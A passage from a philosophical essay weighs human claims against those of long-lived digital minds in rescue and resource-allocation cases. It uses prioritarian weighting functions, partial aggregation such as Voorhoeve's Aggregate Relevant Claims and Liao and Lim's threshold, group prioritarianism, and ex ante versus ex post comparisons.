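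Neither view gives H any extra weight against young D. Each would die with 40 units, so neither is worse off than the other. Comparing them with third parties wouldn't change this, because the two would be equally far above or below everyone else.

### Three weighting functions

Most prioritarians let the weight of a unit of wellbeing fall gradually as wellbeing rises, instead of fixing a single number k. They apply an increasing function f to each individual's wellbeing w, much as Voorhoeve's version of the Complaint Model applies v, and the strength of a claim is again how much rescue raises the function's value. The function is also concave, so each further unit of wellbeing adds less than the one before.

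If f is the square root, one more unit raises f by about 0.08 for H, who has had 40, and by about 0.016 for old D, who has had 1,000. The unit therefore matters about five times as much for H as for old D.

The table shows what each would lose by dying, using lifetime totals for w. The figures are comparable only within a row.

| Function | H's claim | Young D's claim | Old D's claim | Whom to save |
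|---|---|---|---|---|
| √w | 2.62 | About 994 | About 969 | D |
| ln w (natural logarithm) | 0.69 | 10.1 | 6.9 | D |
| −1/w | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.001 | Young D, but H against old D |

The square root gives the same figures as in the Complaint Model, and D wins easily. The logarithm gives the same value to every doubling of someone's wellbeing. Rescue would double H's total wellbeing once. It would double young D's total between 14 and 15 times and old D's about ten times, so H still loses to both.

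With −1/w, H's gain counts for more than 12 times old D's. The function is negative for every positive w, but only differences matter. It rises towards zero as w increases but never reaches it. Old D starts at −0.001, so it can't gain more than 0.001, however long or well it lives. Young D starts at −0.025, so it can gain almost 0.025, nearly twice H's gain of 0.0125.

### An upper limit on the value of one life

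Nojoumian (2024), in *Partial Aggregation for Prioritarians*, calls views that use a function with an upper bound "bounded prioritarianism". He recommends them because they avoid what he calls Large Benefits Win, the implication that a large enough benefit to others can outweigh any harm to a worse-off person. He proves that prioritarians who use a continuous function face this implication if and only if the function has no upper bound.

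Suppose first that f has an upper bound c, and that the worst off of n beneficiaries starts at level b. None of them can gain more than c − f(b) in moral value, so together they can't gain more than n × (c − f(b)), however much wellbeing they receive. If f has no lower bound, the victim's possible loss in moral value is unlimited, so some losses to her will exceed anything the beneficiaries could gain.

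Now suppose that f has no upper bound. Any particular loss to the victim has a fixed moral value, so if the beneficiaries receive enough wellbeing, their gains will outweigh it.

Nojoumian compares outcomes by adding up the beneficiaries' gains, and he concedes that many small benefits can therefore still outweigh a great harm. Prioritarians could avoid this by giving absolute priority to the worst off, but he thinks that would be worse. If one person is at 20 and two others are at 40, absolute priority requires giving the first a tenth of a unit rather than giving the others 100 units each. A contractualist who compares claims one by one doesn't face this dilemma. She never adds up small benefits, so she can use a bounded function to limit how much large ones count, without absolute priority.

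The bound alone doesn't guarantee that H will beat old D, because the theorem shows only that some losses are too great for any benefit to outweigh, and H's loss of 40 units may not be one of them. Nojoumian also discusses a family of bounded functions called Kolm-Pollak, f(w) = −e^(−βw), where a larger β makes the value of extra wellbeing level off sooner. If β is 0.0001, H's claim is about 0.004 and old D's is about 0.9. H would win only against minds that had already had more than about 55,000 units.

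With −1/w, the corresponding figure is 80 units, so H's claim is stronger than that of any mind that has already had that many or more, even if the mind would go on to have a trillion more. This is because H's claim is 1/40 − 1/80 = 1/80, and the claim of a mind that has already had x units can't exceed 1/x.

A bound can protect humans in this way against minds that are already well off, but not against new ones. H and young D both start from 40 units, and any increasing function gives a higher value to young D's higher total, so young D always has the stronger claim. Even absolute priority for the worst off would favour young D, as Anonymous Pareto did.

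A steeper function can make the gap very small. With −1/w¹⁰, young D's claim is about a tenth of 1 per cent stronger than H's, and a contractualist might reasonably call that a tie and toss a coin. But the gap is small only because nearly all the value comes from the first few units above 40. A woman of H's age who would live five more years would have a claim about 69 per cent as strong as H's.

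An exact tie would require a function that stopped rising at some point, say at 80 units. But then a person who had already had 80 good years would have no complaint about dying, and a rescuer would have to let her drown to spare a younger stranger a headache.

Very new minds are a further problem for −1/w, which drops without limit as lifetime wellbeing approaches zero. Suppose a mind started four days ago has had about 0.01 units of wellbeing and would run for only four more days. Its claim to those days is 1/0.01 − 1/0.02, or 50, which is 4,000 times as strong as H's claim to 40 years. A Kolm-Pollak function avoids this result. With β at 0.05, the new mind's claim is about 0.0005 and H's is 0.117. But if the new mind had a million units ahead of it, its claim would be almost 1, and H would lose again.

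### What small sacrifices imply about large ones

A contractualist who limits the value of a life needs a reason besides wanting H to win. Nojoumian finds one in a 2023 result by Jacob Nebel and Orri Stefánsson. Suppose two people are equally well off, and a trade would make one of them 1 per cent better off and the other 0.9 per cent worse off. Many prioritarians would refuse it, although total wellbeing would rise slightly. Nebel and Stefánsson show that if everyone in a large group is equally well off, a prioritarian who refuses the small trade must also refuse to let half of the group lose 10 per cent, no matter how much the other half would gain.

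(This assumes that only proportions matter, so that multiplying everybody's wellbeing by the same number never changes which outcome is better.)

Suppose a prioritarian would never let one person lose half a unit of wellbeing so that another person at the same level could gain a whole unit. If both people are at 100, she must give the unit from 100 to 101 less moral value than the half unit from 99.5 to 100.

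She also refuses the trade at 101, so the unit from 101 to 102 must be worth less than the half unit just below 101. Because f is concave, that half unit is worth at most v/2, half the value of the unit from 100 to 101. By the same argument, the unit from 102 to 103 is worth less than v/4, the next less than v/8, and so on. All the units above 100 are together worth less than 2v, even if there are infinitely many. The unit from 99 to 100 is worth at least 2v, so no gain to one person, however large, can justify taking one unit from the other.

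If a contractualist accepted the percentage version, H would have a very strong case against a mind that had already received 80 units, the same total she would reach if the rescuer saved her. Since a loss of 10 per cent is enough, she would win even if she had lived 72 good years and had only eight left, while the mind had a million.

Nojoumian counts this as support for a bound. Nebel and Stefánsson conclude nearly the opposite. They find it unreasonable to let a modest loss outweigh an unlimited gain, particularly if the person losing would still have an excellent life, and they think this counts against prioritarianism. The case of the eight years suggests that their objection has some force. It seems less reasonable for H to insist on the last eight years of a full life while her rival loses a million than to insist on 40 years when her rival has already had a long life.

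A contractualist can avoid the extreme result by accepting the small trade. Someone who uses −1/w would accept it, because she would refuse only if the loss exceeded about 0.98 per cent. For two people at the same level, only a loss of half or more would then outweigh every possible gain, and H faces exactly that loss, from 80 to 40. To refuse the original trade, a contractualist would need a function roughly as steep as −1/w¹⁰. Simple pairwise comparison doesn't require her to refuse it either, because it favours whoever has more at stake, here the person who would gain 1 per cent.

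### Lifetime or present wellbeing

All these figures rank H and D by lifetime wellbeing. Parfit does the same with Jack, who is badly off because he will die at 30 while the others will live to 70. But Scanlon's example of pain ranks people by how well off they are now.

If extra weight depends only on how well off each is now, old D's first 1,000 units no longer weaken its claim. Suppose H and old D both live at one unit a year. They are equally well off today, so neither gets extra weight, and old D has the stronger claim because it has a million units at stake.

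Ranking by present welfare makes more difference if D's years are far better than H's. Suppose young D has been running for two weeks at 1,000 units a year, and so has had about 40 units, the same as H. On a lifetime ranking, D gets no less weight than H. On a present ranking, D is a thousand times better off. With −1/w, the weight of a unit is 1/w², so each of D's units would count for a millionth as much as one of H's. D's million units would then be worth one of H's, and H would win by 40 to 1.

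However, ranking D and H by how well off they are now is hard to defend when the threat is death. D may be blissful today, but whichever of them the rescuer leaves behind will have nothing tomorrow. How much life each of them got seems more important than how happy they were just before they died.

A lifetime ranking is less convincing for pain. Suppose a woman who has had 80 good years and a man who has had 20 are both in pain tonight. With −1/w, her pain would have to be 16 times as bad as his to give her an equal claim to relief. Most people would treat whoever was in more pain. A contractualist could use present wellbeing for pain and lifetime wellbeing for rescues, which would fit both Scanlon's example and Parfit's. H would then have extra weight against old D but none against young D.

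Lifetime totals also depend on when a digital mind's life began. If an operator copies old D and deletes the original, the copy remembers 1,000 good units but may be a new individual that has had none of them. If so, with −1/w, the copying would turn one of the weakest claims into one of the strongest. H could reply that a mind with all of old D's memories, skills and friendships isn't badly off in a way that should put it ahead of her. But she would then be measuring disadvantage by something other than the wellbeing an individual has had.

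### Giving priority to groups

None of the functions applied to lifetime totals protects H against young D. In 2024 the philosopher Frank Hong, trying to explain why it would be wrong to replace humanity with super-beneficiaries, proposed giving the extra weight to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times her wellbeing. Ordinary prioritarians have to regard replacing her with them as an improvement, along with every later replacement until no humans are left.

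(A contractualist can object to the swap without a new theory, since minds that nobody creates have no complaint.)

Under Hong's group prioritarianism, the value of an outcome is

g(W_s) + g(W_h),

where W_s is the total wellbeing of super-beneficiaries, W_h is the total wellbeing of humans, and g is a concave function. The better off a group already is, the less a further unit for one of its members adds.

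Hong uses this formula to divide up the world's resources. Suppose super-beneficiaries get 1,000 times as much wellbeing as humans from the same resources. If g is the square root, the best division gives humans about 0.1 per cent. If g is the logarithm, each group gets half, because doubling a group's resources then has the same value however efficiently the group uses them. If g is the bounded function −1/W, humans get about 97 per cent. The division depends almost entirely on the choice of g, and Hong doesn't claim to know which g is correct.

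It also depends on what counts as a group. If every individual is a group of one, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to a single group, it becomes something like utilitarianism. Hong suggests that the groups that matter are those that help explain large differences in wellbeing. Humans and super-beneficiaries would qualify, but people whose surnames begin with K would not. He doesn't offer a full theory, and he thinks people can work out which groups matter only by consulting their judgements about distribution. That makes it hard to use the groups as independent support for humanity's share.

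Digital minds might also form more than one group. Shulman and Bostrom expect some of them to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. If there were ten digital groups, all equally efficient, humans' share under the logarithm would fall from one half to one eleventh.

Group weights could protect H against young D. With the logarithm, H's 40 units would outweigh D's million if digital minds as a group already had more than about 25,000 times the total wellbeing of humans. With the square root, the ratio would have to be more than about 625 million.

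But this abandons the individualist restriction. Young D's fate would depend on how other digital minds were doing. Its rescuer would have to tell it that it must die after only 40 units because many strangers who also run on computers are happy. D gets nothing from their happiness, just as Jones got nothing from the viewers' enjoyment of the match. H's claim, too, would be strong only because humans as a group were badly off.

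The same feature can work against people with very little. Hong imagines a few very rich royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. The larger group may have more total wellbeing because of its size. Adding one more royal with a mediocre life could then do more good than doubling the wellbeing of everybody else. Hong considers other ways of measuring a group's wellbeing that might avoid this, but he suggests that we may have to accept some results like this for humanity to survive.

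Shulman and Bostrom suggest a division of resources that doesn't use priority weights. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. A utilitarian would consider the third option about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find it at least 90 per cent as desirable as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world astronomically richer. They offer it as a compromise for people who disagree, or who aren't sure which moral theory is right. If g is the square root, Hong's formula also gives humans 0.01 per cent when super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient, but a different share at any other efficiency.

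A contractualist would ask what 0.01 per cent would mean for each person. If the world became 10,000 times richer, that share would equal everything humans have today, and few of them would have much to complain about. If the world became only a hundred times richer, the same share would be a hundredth of what humans have now, and many would starve.

Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether a compromise that looks attractive in advance would still be permissible to carry out once the digital minds existed. Suppose an operator is about to delete a mind for lack of electricity, while a reserve of electricity for humans is full. If the mind has had 40 units and has a million ahead of it, it has a far stronger claim to the electricity than someone who wants to heat a swimming pool. Under every function in the table, it also has a stronger claim than H would have if she needed the electricity for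 life support.

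## Many humans against one digital mind

Suppose young D is about to lose its electricity, which could instead keep a thousand humans alive. Each of them, like H, has 40 good years ahead. A rescuer who compares pairwise weighs D's loss of a million units against each human's loss of 40. D has the stronger complaint every time, so the rescuer saves D. She would have to do the same even if the electricity could save the whole human population.

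Eight billion humans who each lost 40 units would lose 320 billion in total, 320,000 times as much as D would. A utilitarian would save D rather than H alone, but would save the humans if there were more than 25,000 of them. A contractualist who never adds complaints together would save D no matter how many humans died as a result.

D can defend this verdict with the argument that protected Jones from the football viewers. Each human has very little to lose compared with D, and no individual would bear the humans' combined loss of 320 billion units. The humans can answer that dying is nothing like missing half a match. But 40 units is the same fraction of D's million as 14 hours is of H's 40 years, and a contractualist wouldn't let H die so that any number of strangers could each live 14 hours longer.

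Giving priority to the worse off doesn't change this for young D, whose claim was stronger than H's under every function in the last table. Old D would lose under −1/w, but it would lose even to H alone, so the number of humans makes no difference there either.

### Aggregate Relevant Claims

Pairwise comparison alone seems too strict even among humans, because it would require a doctor to save one patient from death rather than a million from paraplegia. In his 1998 book, Scanlon therefore let numbers count when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Tomlin (2017) calls this the Relevance View in *On Limited Aggregation*, and remarks that Scanlon would find it challenging to fit into his contractualism.

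Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, developed the idea into a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. He defends it further in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), using a case in which a health official can either save one young adult from death or prevent some number of lesser harms. Voorhoeve thinks that enough cases of paraplegia would outweigh the death, but no number of day-long headaches would. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 64 per cent agreed with him on both counts. Another 31 per cent would always save the life, and about 5 per cent thought that enough headaches could outweigh it. He warns that the sample is unrepresentative, probably even of philosophers.

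The principle has five parts:

1. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim.
2. Claims compete if nobody can satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain, and the worse off she would otherwise be.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim.
5. The rescuer should satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

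D and the humans all have claims, which compete because there isn't enough electricity to save everyone. Even if D is better off, the third part doesn't give the humans priority, because Voorhoeve allows that someone fairly well off who would gain a lot can have a stronger claim than someone worse off who would gain a little. If a claim's strength is simply the number of units at stake, D's claim has a strength of 1,000,000 and each human's has a strength of 40.

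Voorhoeve doesn't give a figure for how strong a claim must be to count. Suppose a claim doesn't count if it is less than a thousandth as strong as the strongest claim against it. Each human's claim is one 25,000th as strong as D's, so none of them count. The rescuer then compares D's million units with zero, and saves D however many humans there are.

This cut-off produces a strange jump. If D had 40,000 units ahead of it, the humans' claims would be barely relevant, and 1,001 humans would outweigh it. If D had one more unit ahead of it, their claims would be irrelevant, so even eight billion humans wouldn't outweigh it.

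A cut-off of a thousandth may be too generous to the humans. Voorhoeve supposes, for the sake of argument, that losing a finger is not relevant when compared with losing a life. If losing a finger made each of H's 40 years 1 per cent worse, she would lose 0.4 units, a hundredth of what she would lose by dying. A cut-off that excluded the finger would also exclude H's death whenever her rival had at least 4,000 good years ahead.

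Priority for the worse off, which the third part of the principle already allows, helps somewhat. With square-root weights, H's claim is about one 380th of young D's, which is enough for the looser cut-off but not for the stricter one. With logarithmic weights, it is about a fifteenth, which is probably enough for either. So whether the human race counts at all against D could depend on which weighting is used.

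### Kalish's long-lived being

Devin Kalish reached a similar result without digital minds in the forum essay *Partial Aggregation's Utility Monster*. Partial aggregation views, such as Voorhoeve's, add up some claims but not others. Kalish still agrees with the essay but has taken it down to submit a modified version to a journal.

Kalish imagines a being that will live for a trillion years. Its vision is slightly blurry for a few minutes every morning. A doctor has one dose of a serum that could either cure the being's eyes permanently or spare another patient several days of suffering as bad as torture.

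One premise is that harms add up within a life. *Separateness of persons*, an article on a website about utilitarianism, describes this as widely agreed. A trillion years contain about 365 trillion blurry mornings. If the being lives long enough, its total loss will exceed the patient's, and the doctor would have to cure the being's eyes and leave the patient to suffer.

The other premise is that a claim is irrelevant if a competing claim is much stronger. Kalish supposes, for illustration, that 100 times as strong is enough. If the being lives for 100 trillion years instead of one trillion, the patient's claim becomes irrelevant, and so would the same claim from anyone else. The doctor would then have to cure the blurry vision even if this left infinitely many people in agony.

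Kalish thinks the first premise is weaker than it looks. A drug might spread the pain of an operation over such an enormously long time that the patient barely notices it at any moment. The total pain would be the same, but most people would call the drug an excellent painkiller and find it absurd to insist that it did nothing. Temkin (2009) also argues that adding up the parts of a life is often a deeply implausible way to judge the whole. He discusses a "Single Life Repugnant Conclusion", the idea that a barely worthwhile life could be better than any excellent one if it lasted long enough.

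These doubts support the tortured patients' claims more than the claims of the humans competing with D. Someone can deny that many blurry mornings add up to something as bad as agony and still think that D's million good years are worth far more than H's 40, since each of D's years would be as good as one of H's.

Kalish prefers to apply partial aggregation to moments of people's lives instead of to whole people. A moment of torture is far worse than a moment of blurred vision, so the patients would win. This would also help the humans against D. If D would live at an ordinary human level, none of its hours would be worth more than one of theirs. All the hours would then be relevant, and more than 25,000 humans would outweigh D.

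But a contractualist would give up a lot by accepting this. In the power station example, a woman needed electricity to live 40 more years, and a trillion digital minds could each have used it for nine good hours. Their hours are as good as hers, so if the operator compares hours instead of individuals, the woman loses to any group of more than 40,000 such minds. Kalish is willing to stop treating the separateness of persons as the reason for limiting aggregation, but that separateness was much of the reason for comparing pairwise.

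Kalish also considers treating every sufficiently serious harm as relevant, no matter what claim it competes with. If torture is always relevant, enough tortured patients will outweigh the being's blurry vision. Kalish objects that a single tortured patient would still lose to the trillion-year being, and that the rule would not help patients whose harms fall just below the threshold. If a broken leg were not quite serious enough, the doctor would still have to cure the being's eyes rather than mend infinitely many broken legs.

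Kalish also suspects that this solution appeals to people only because they can't imagine a harm that exceeds torture by as much as torture exceeds a speck of dust in the eye. If they could, they might want torture to be irrelevant beside it. This is less troubling in D's case, because D's loss consists of more years of a familiar kind, and it isn't obvious that someone who fully grasped how long a million years is would stop caring whether eight billion humans died.

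### Putting one's own life first

A contractualist can also question whether relevance depends on a ratio at all. Voorhoeve's own test is whether the rescuer could sympathise with a person who wanted to put her own claim ahead of the strongest competing one. To apply it, the rescuer imagines being in that person's place and caring about herself as much as morality permits.

Suppose a man is about to become paraplegic. He can spend his own resources on preventing this or on curing a stranger's terminal illness, and nobody else can help either of them. Voorhoeve thinks curing the stranger would be admirable, but the man may help himself instead. Paraplegia is therefore relevant to death. If the man were about to get a headache, he would have to cure the stranger, so a headache is not relevant to death.

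Suppose H owns a generator that can power either her life support or D's server. Most people would think she may keep it for herself, even though D would gain far more. If they are right, one can sympathise with her desire to put her own life first, so her claim is relevant even though it is one 25,000th as strong as D's. The other humans' claims are relevant for the same reason. D may also want to put its own life first, so the rescuer has to add up the claims on each side.

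Steuwer uses the same test in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* and explains why it should matter to the people a rescuer fails to help. The rescuer can tell someone with a headache that even he, with all the concern he may permissibly have for himself, would not have been allowed to cure it instead of saving a stranger's life. He therefore can't complain that the rescuer, who has no special concern for him, didn't cure it either. The rescuer can't say this to H, who would have been allowed to save herself.

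Steuwer also argues that a rescuer owes a respectful justification to anyone she leaves to die. Telling a man that she was busy preventing headaches would trivialise his death, but telling D that she was saving eight billion lives would not trivialise D's.

However, Voorhoeve says that relevant claims "cannot differ tremendously in strength" from the strongest competing claim. He uses this to reassure people who distrust aggregation that his principle never departs very far from satisfying the strongest claim. H's claim passes the test even though it is far weaker than the strongest competing claim, so the reassurance fails. A contractualist who wants human deaths to count should still keep the test, because Voorhoeve argues for it independently and presents the reassurance as a consequence of it.

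D could reply that H's permission to save herself ends when a stranger has enough to lose. One way to model the permission is to let each person give her own interests some fixed multiple of the weight she gives a stranger's. For H to keep the generator, the multiple would have to be at least 25,000. But she could then refuse to give up more than 14 hours of good life to save a stranger with 40 years left, which seems far too selfish.

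The permission is more plausible if it depends on what H would have to give up. Losing 14 hours is a small sacrifice, but she would die if she gave up the generator. Few people think she would have to die to save two strangers, or ten. It is less clear that she may refuse to die for 25,000, and D could point out that it has as much to lose as all of them together.

### A threshold for grave losses

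On the Threshold Approach in Liao and Lim's *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots* (2024), claims are all relevant to one another if the losses at stake are above a fixed level of gravity, and claims below that level never count against claims above it. Death and the loss of both legs are above the threshold, so enough people losing both legs can outweigh one death, but no number of liver spots can, because they fall below it.

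They use Liao's theory of fundamental conditions to illustrate where the line might be. Fundamental conditions are the goods, capacities and options that human beings need to pursue the basic activities of a good life, such as close relationships, learning about the world, creative work and play, and appreciating beauty. Someone who can't move at all has lost a fundamental condition, unlike someone who can't dunk a basketball.

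Since the theory is about what people need "qua human beings", a rescuer has to adapt it before applying it to D. D needs no food, water or air, but it could have friends, learn things and appreciate beauty, and it can't do any of these without electricity. If she didn't adapt the theory, D's death might not count as a grave loss, and H would win simply because the list was written for humans. If she adapts it, the deaths of D and of every human are above the line, so they are all relevant, and enough humans will outweigh D.

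The approach also protects H alone if D wants the electricity for something other than survival. Liao and Lim imagine a choice between saving one person's limb and giving a million dollars each to a million people who already have all the fundamental conditions and would spend the money on luxuries. They would save the limb. If D were safe and wanted the electricity only to become happier, its claim would also be below the line, even if it stood to gain a million units.

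A fixed line has another advantage when D is in the same place as the humans. Suppose 40,000 humans are trapped at one site and 600 digital minds, each with 2,000 units to lose, at another. The humans would lose 1,600,000 units in total and the minds 1,200,000. If the cut-off is a thousandth, all of these claims are relevant, so the rescuer should save the humans. Then she learns that D is trapped with them. If she has to compare every claim with the strongest one at either site, the humans' claims are now too weak to count beside D's. The 600 minds' claims still count, and together they outweigh D's million units. She therefore has to save the minds and leave D and all 40,000 humans to die.

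Tomlin uses a case like this, about a lifeboat crew, against the Relevance View. He considers comparing each claim only with claims on the other side, which would favor saving the humans here. But then equally strong claims can count on one side and not on the other. Steuwer deals with both problems by giving the individual with the strongest claim a veto over irrelevant claims. The veto applies only if counting those claims would stop that individual from being saved. Liao and Lim don't need a veto, because a human's death is above the line whether or not D is there.

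Putting the line in the right place is harder. The woman in the power station example had 40,000 times as much to lose as each of the minds that wanted nine more hours, and D has 25,000 times as much to lose as H. These ratios are so close that a rule based on ratios alone will almost certainly treat the two cases alike. To protect the woman from the trillion minds and still let the human race outweigh D, the line has to fall between nine hours and 40 years of life.

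Liao and Lim would probably set the line too low to exclude the digital minds' claims. They place a very bad case of flu above it, and say that hours of paralysis can be above it too, because they could make someone miss important basic activities. If nine hours of life are also above the line, the trillion minds' claims are relevant to the woman's and far outweigh it. Even without digital minds, about 2,100 cases of flu would outweigh her 40 years if each case cost someone a week of good life.

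A contractualist could move the line up to, say, the loss of several years of life. Wherever she puts it, a loss just above it will outrank any number of losses just below it. Liao and Lim answer that such losses may differ in kind more than they seem to, as when only the slightly deeper of two cuts damages a muscle. They also allow the line to be fuzzy. The first answer isn't much help if two losses differ only by a day of life, so she would probably need a fuzzy line.

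### How many humans would outweigh D

Even if human deaths are relevant, a contractualist needs a reason to count them together, since no human would suffer more than one death. Steuwer prefers to speak of balancing claims against one another. He compares this to pairing off the members of two sets to see which is larger, without counting either set. This works well when the claims are equal, but when it takes 25,000 human claims to balance D's, it is hard to see how the rescuer could know that they balance without adding them up. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, also tries to make the numbers count "without directly counting the numbers", and offers contractualists an individualist rationale for partial aggregation.

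If one of these arguments succeeds, the number of humans needed depends on how much weight the rescuer gives to the worse off. The table shows the smallest number of humans in H's position who would outweigh each mind, using the weighting functions from the last section. The last column covers a mind that has had 40 units, like young D, but has a trillion more ahead of it.

| How the rescuer weighs claims | Young D | Old D | Young mind with a trillion units ahead |
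|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wellbeing | 25,001 | 25,001 | Just over 25 billion |
| √w | 380 | 370 | About 382,000 |
| ln w | 15 | 10 | 35 |
| −1/w | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Strict pairwise comparison | No number | No number, or 1 with −1/w | No number |

If losses are measured in plain wellbeing, the number of humans needed to outweigh the mind rises in proportion to what the mind has to lose. A mind with a trillion good years ahead would outweigh all humans now alive combined, so counting human deaths as relevant would no longer be enough to save the humans.

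With −1/w, two humans outweigh young D however long it would live, because the function has the kind of upper bound that Nojoumian recommends, and this keeps D's claim below twice the strength of H's. But the same function makes very new minds very hard to outweigh. It would take thousands of humans to outweigh the four-day-old mind from the last section, even though that mind had only four more days to live.

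The logarithm may be the most reasonable of the four. Under it, a small group of humans can outweigh a mind with a million years ahead of it, and a group only slightly larger can outweigh one with a trillion. But it does not protect H alone, or H and 13 others.

These numbers also depend on all the humans needing rescue at once. Suppose instead that D needs a rare component every ten years, and that each component could save one human with 40 years to live. At each repair, D would lose its whole remaining life without the component, while the human would lose 40 years. D therefore wins almost every time under plain wellbeing, even if human deaths are relevant. Over a million years, nearly 100,000 humans die and lose about four million units in total so that D can have one million.

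If the rescuer considered all the repairs together and added up the humans' claims, she would refuse to begin. The philosopher Joe Horton argues that partial aggregation gives unacceptable verdicts in sequences of choices like this. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that partial aggregation actually conflicts with certain principles about how choices at different times should fit together, and he rejects those principles. But the rescuer still has to know whether she is choosing a single repair or a policy of repairing D for as long as it lasts. A utilitarian would refuse the first component, because it would give D only ten years before the next one was due, while a human would lose 40.

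## Grounds for refusing other than the size of the loss

A contractualist doesn't have to measure every complaint in wellbeing. H can also object to how a principle would let others treat her, even if someone else would lose just as much under another principle.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractualism describes a principle that allocates benefits and burdens by race. A lottery might produce the same burdens, so someone who loses out under the racial principle can't base her objection only on the size of her burden. She can object that the principle treats her race as a reason to burden her. In another example, a lawn will survive if 90 per cent of people keep off it. If only a privileged racial minority may walk on it, everyone else can object, even if they would rather ban everyone, which wouldn't give them any more access to the lawn.

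It also matters whether a harm comes from somebody's choice. The same entry compares torture with a lightning strike that causes similar injuries, and suggests that torture is morally much worse because another person inflicts it. Suikkanen explains that the victim can take the wrongdoer's point of view and see that he knew what he was doing to her and chose to disregard it. Suikkanen calls this a "second-order evil" on top of the injury. Parfit adds that the strength of someone's objection may depend on who is responsible for there being a burden to bear.

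Scanlon puts most weight on what John Stuart Mill called security. People want others not to harm them, but they also want to be confident that others accept principles against doing so. Scanlon uses this to respond to a case of Parfit's in which Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many. Most people think the gift would be admirable but not obligatory. Parfit thought Scanlon's theory made it obligatory, because White has more at stake.

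Scanlon replies that everyone would have to live under the principle, both as a possible donor and as a possible recipient. If White could demand Grey's organ because White would benefit more, a third person who would benefit even more could later demand it from White. So White couldn't count on the extra years that were his reason for demanding it. Scanlon thinks this makes White's objection to letting Grey keep the organ too weak, though he allows that others may disagree.

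### Whether being a super-beneficiary is a standpoint

Contractualists test a principle by considering the standpoints of those it might affect and the "generic reasons" that people in those positions would plausibly have, as Martin explains. They don't ask what each person happens to want. The philosopher Corey Katz describes an interpretation on which principles are justifiable to types of people, such as children, students or strangers, instead of particular people. The case for a duty to rescue is therefore no weaker if one drowning man cares little about being saved.

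D will die without help and would live a million good years with it. This standpoint seems generic enough because, like being young, it is a fact about D's situation, and any other mind in that situation would have the same reason to want rescue.

A digital mind's standpoint still counts even though no human could ever occupy it. Scanlon's contractualists know who they are, unlike people behind a veil of ignorance, and they consider other people's reasons because they want to be able to justify themselves to those people. A man can't, for example, reject a principle that requires midwives to help women in labour just because he will never be in labour.

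It does, however, change each side's arguments about organ donation. Suppose H has a power cell in her chest that keeps her heart beating, and the same cell could run D's server. If everyone had to give up vital parts to whoever would benefit more, H might have to give hers to D but could never demand one of D's. In her dealings with D, the principle could only make her worse off, so she has a stronger objection to it than Grey has.

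But D also has a stronger reason than White to want the principle. White might have to pass the organ on, whereas no human would benefit enough from the power cell to justify taking it from D. Scanlon's reply to Parfit is therefore weaker against a super-beneficiary, unless there are other minds with even more to lose than D.

Suppose there are minds with more to lose than D, and that each year D has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having to surrender its parts to one of them. D could then expect to live for only about 10,000 years instead of a million, a loss of 99 per cent of its future. The same yearly risk would shorten H's 40 years by about a month on average. Every mind except the one with the most to lose would be at risk under the principle, but D would have much more reason than H to want everyone to keep their own parts.

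### Before and after anyone knows who will lose

People want security before they know whether they will ever be in danger, which raises the question of when to compare their complaints. An *ex ante* comparison uses each individual's prospects before the outcome is known, while an *ex post* comparison uses what individuals will actually lose. *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues* (Steuwer 2021) illustrates the difference with a trapped miner, who may be Anne or any of a large group of others. The money for rescuing her could instead cure many sore throats. Ex ante, each miner has only a weak claim because she is probably not the one trapped, but ex post, one miner will die unless she is rescued.

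Humans' claims could be much weaker relative to D's if the comparison is ex ante. Suppose D needs electricity that one human in a million will also need, and nobody knows which human. Each human has a one in a million chance of losing 40 units, equivalent to about 21 minutes of good life. D is certain to lose a million units without the electricity, so its claim is 25 billion times as strong as any human's, whereas ex post it is 25,000 times as strong as that of the human who needs the electricity.

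Uncertainty about which digital mind is in danger has the opposite effect. If H certainly needs the electricity, and so does one unknown mind out of 100,000 minds like D, each mind has an expected loss of ten units. H's loss of 40 units gives her the strongest claim ex ante, but not ex post, because one of the minds will lose a million. Her ex ante advantage would also disappear if a technician identified the mind in danger. The rescuer would then have to give that mind the electricity, even though nobody's eventual loss had changed.

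That makes ex post comparison look more sensible, but it is hard to work out. Steuwer considers a version that counts only the strongest claim anyone would have, discounted by the chance that anyone will be harmed. This version gives the wrong result when many people would be harmed together. If a reactor built to power D had a one in a million chance of exploding and killing everyone on Earth, the strongest human claim against building it would be no stronger than if the explosion would kill only one person.

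Another version takes account of every claim that people would have in each possible outcome, so it needs a way to weigh claims in one outcome against claims in another. Steuwer argues that neither of the two ways he considers is plausible, at least for views that add up relevant claims, and he thinks this strengthens the case for comparing ex ante. If he is right, humans are most vulnerable when one identified mind needs something that imposes a small risk on each of a great many people.

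### Four choices between H and D

Suppose first that a rescuer has one boat and can reach either H or D. A rescuer who goes to D doesn't kill H or use her, and H has no special claim to the boat. She could object that humans would have to live knowing that rescuers would save any super-beneficiary before them. But if rescuers always saved the human, digital minds would have to live knowing that humans would be saved before them, and they would have more to lose.

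Scanlon's reply to Parfit doesn't help her either. He compares the case of Grey and White with Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who can easily save someone from drowning in a pond. A duty to hand over organs makes people's possession of their organs insecure. But a duty to rescue doesn't make being rescued any less valuable, so D's reason for wanting to be rescued keeps its full strength.

H could still object that it's unfair for her to have no chance at all. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, calling a principle unfair isn't enough to reject it. She has to identify something objectionable in how the principle treats her. She would need to show that deciding by the length of someone's future is like deciding by race. Many people would give the last donor heart to a 20-year-old instead of an 80-year-old, which suggests that the two are different. None of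 these grounds protects H from being left behind in a rescue.

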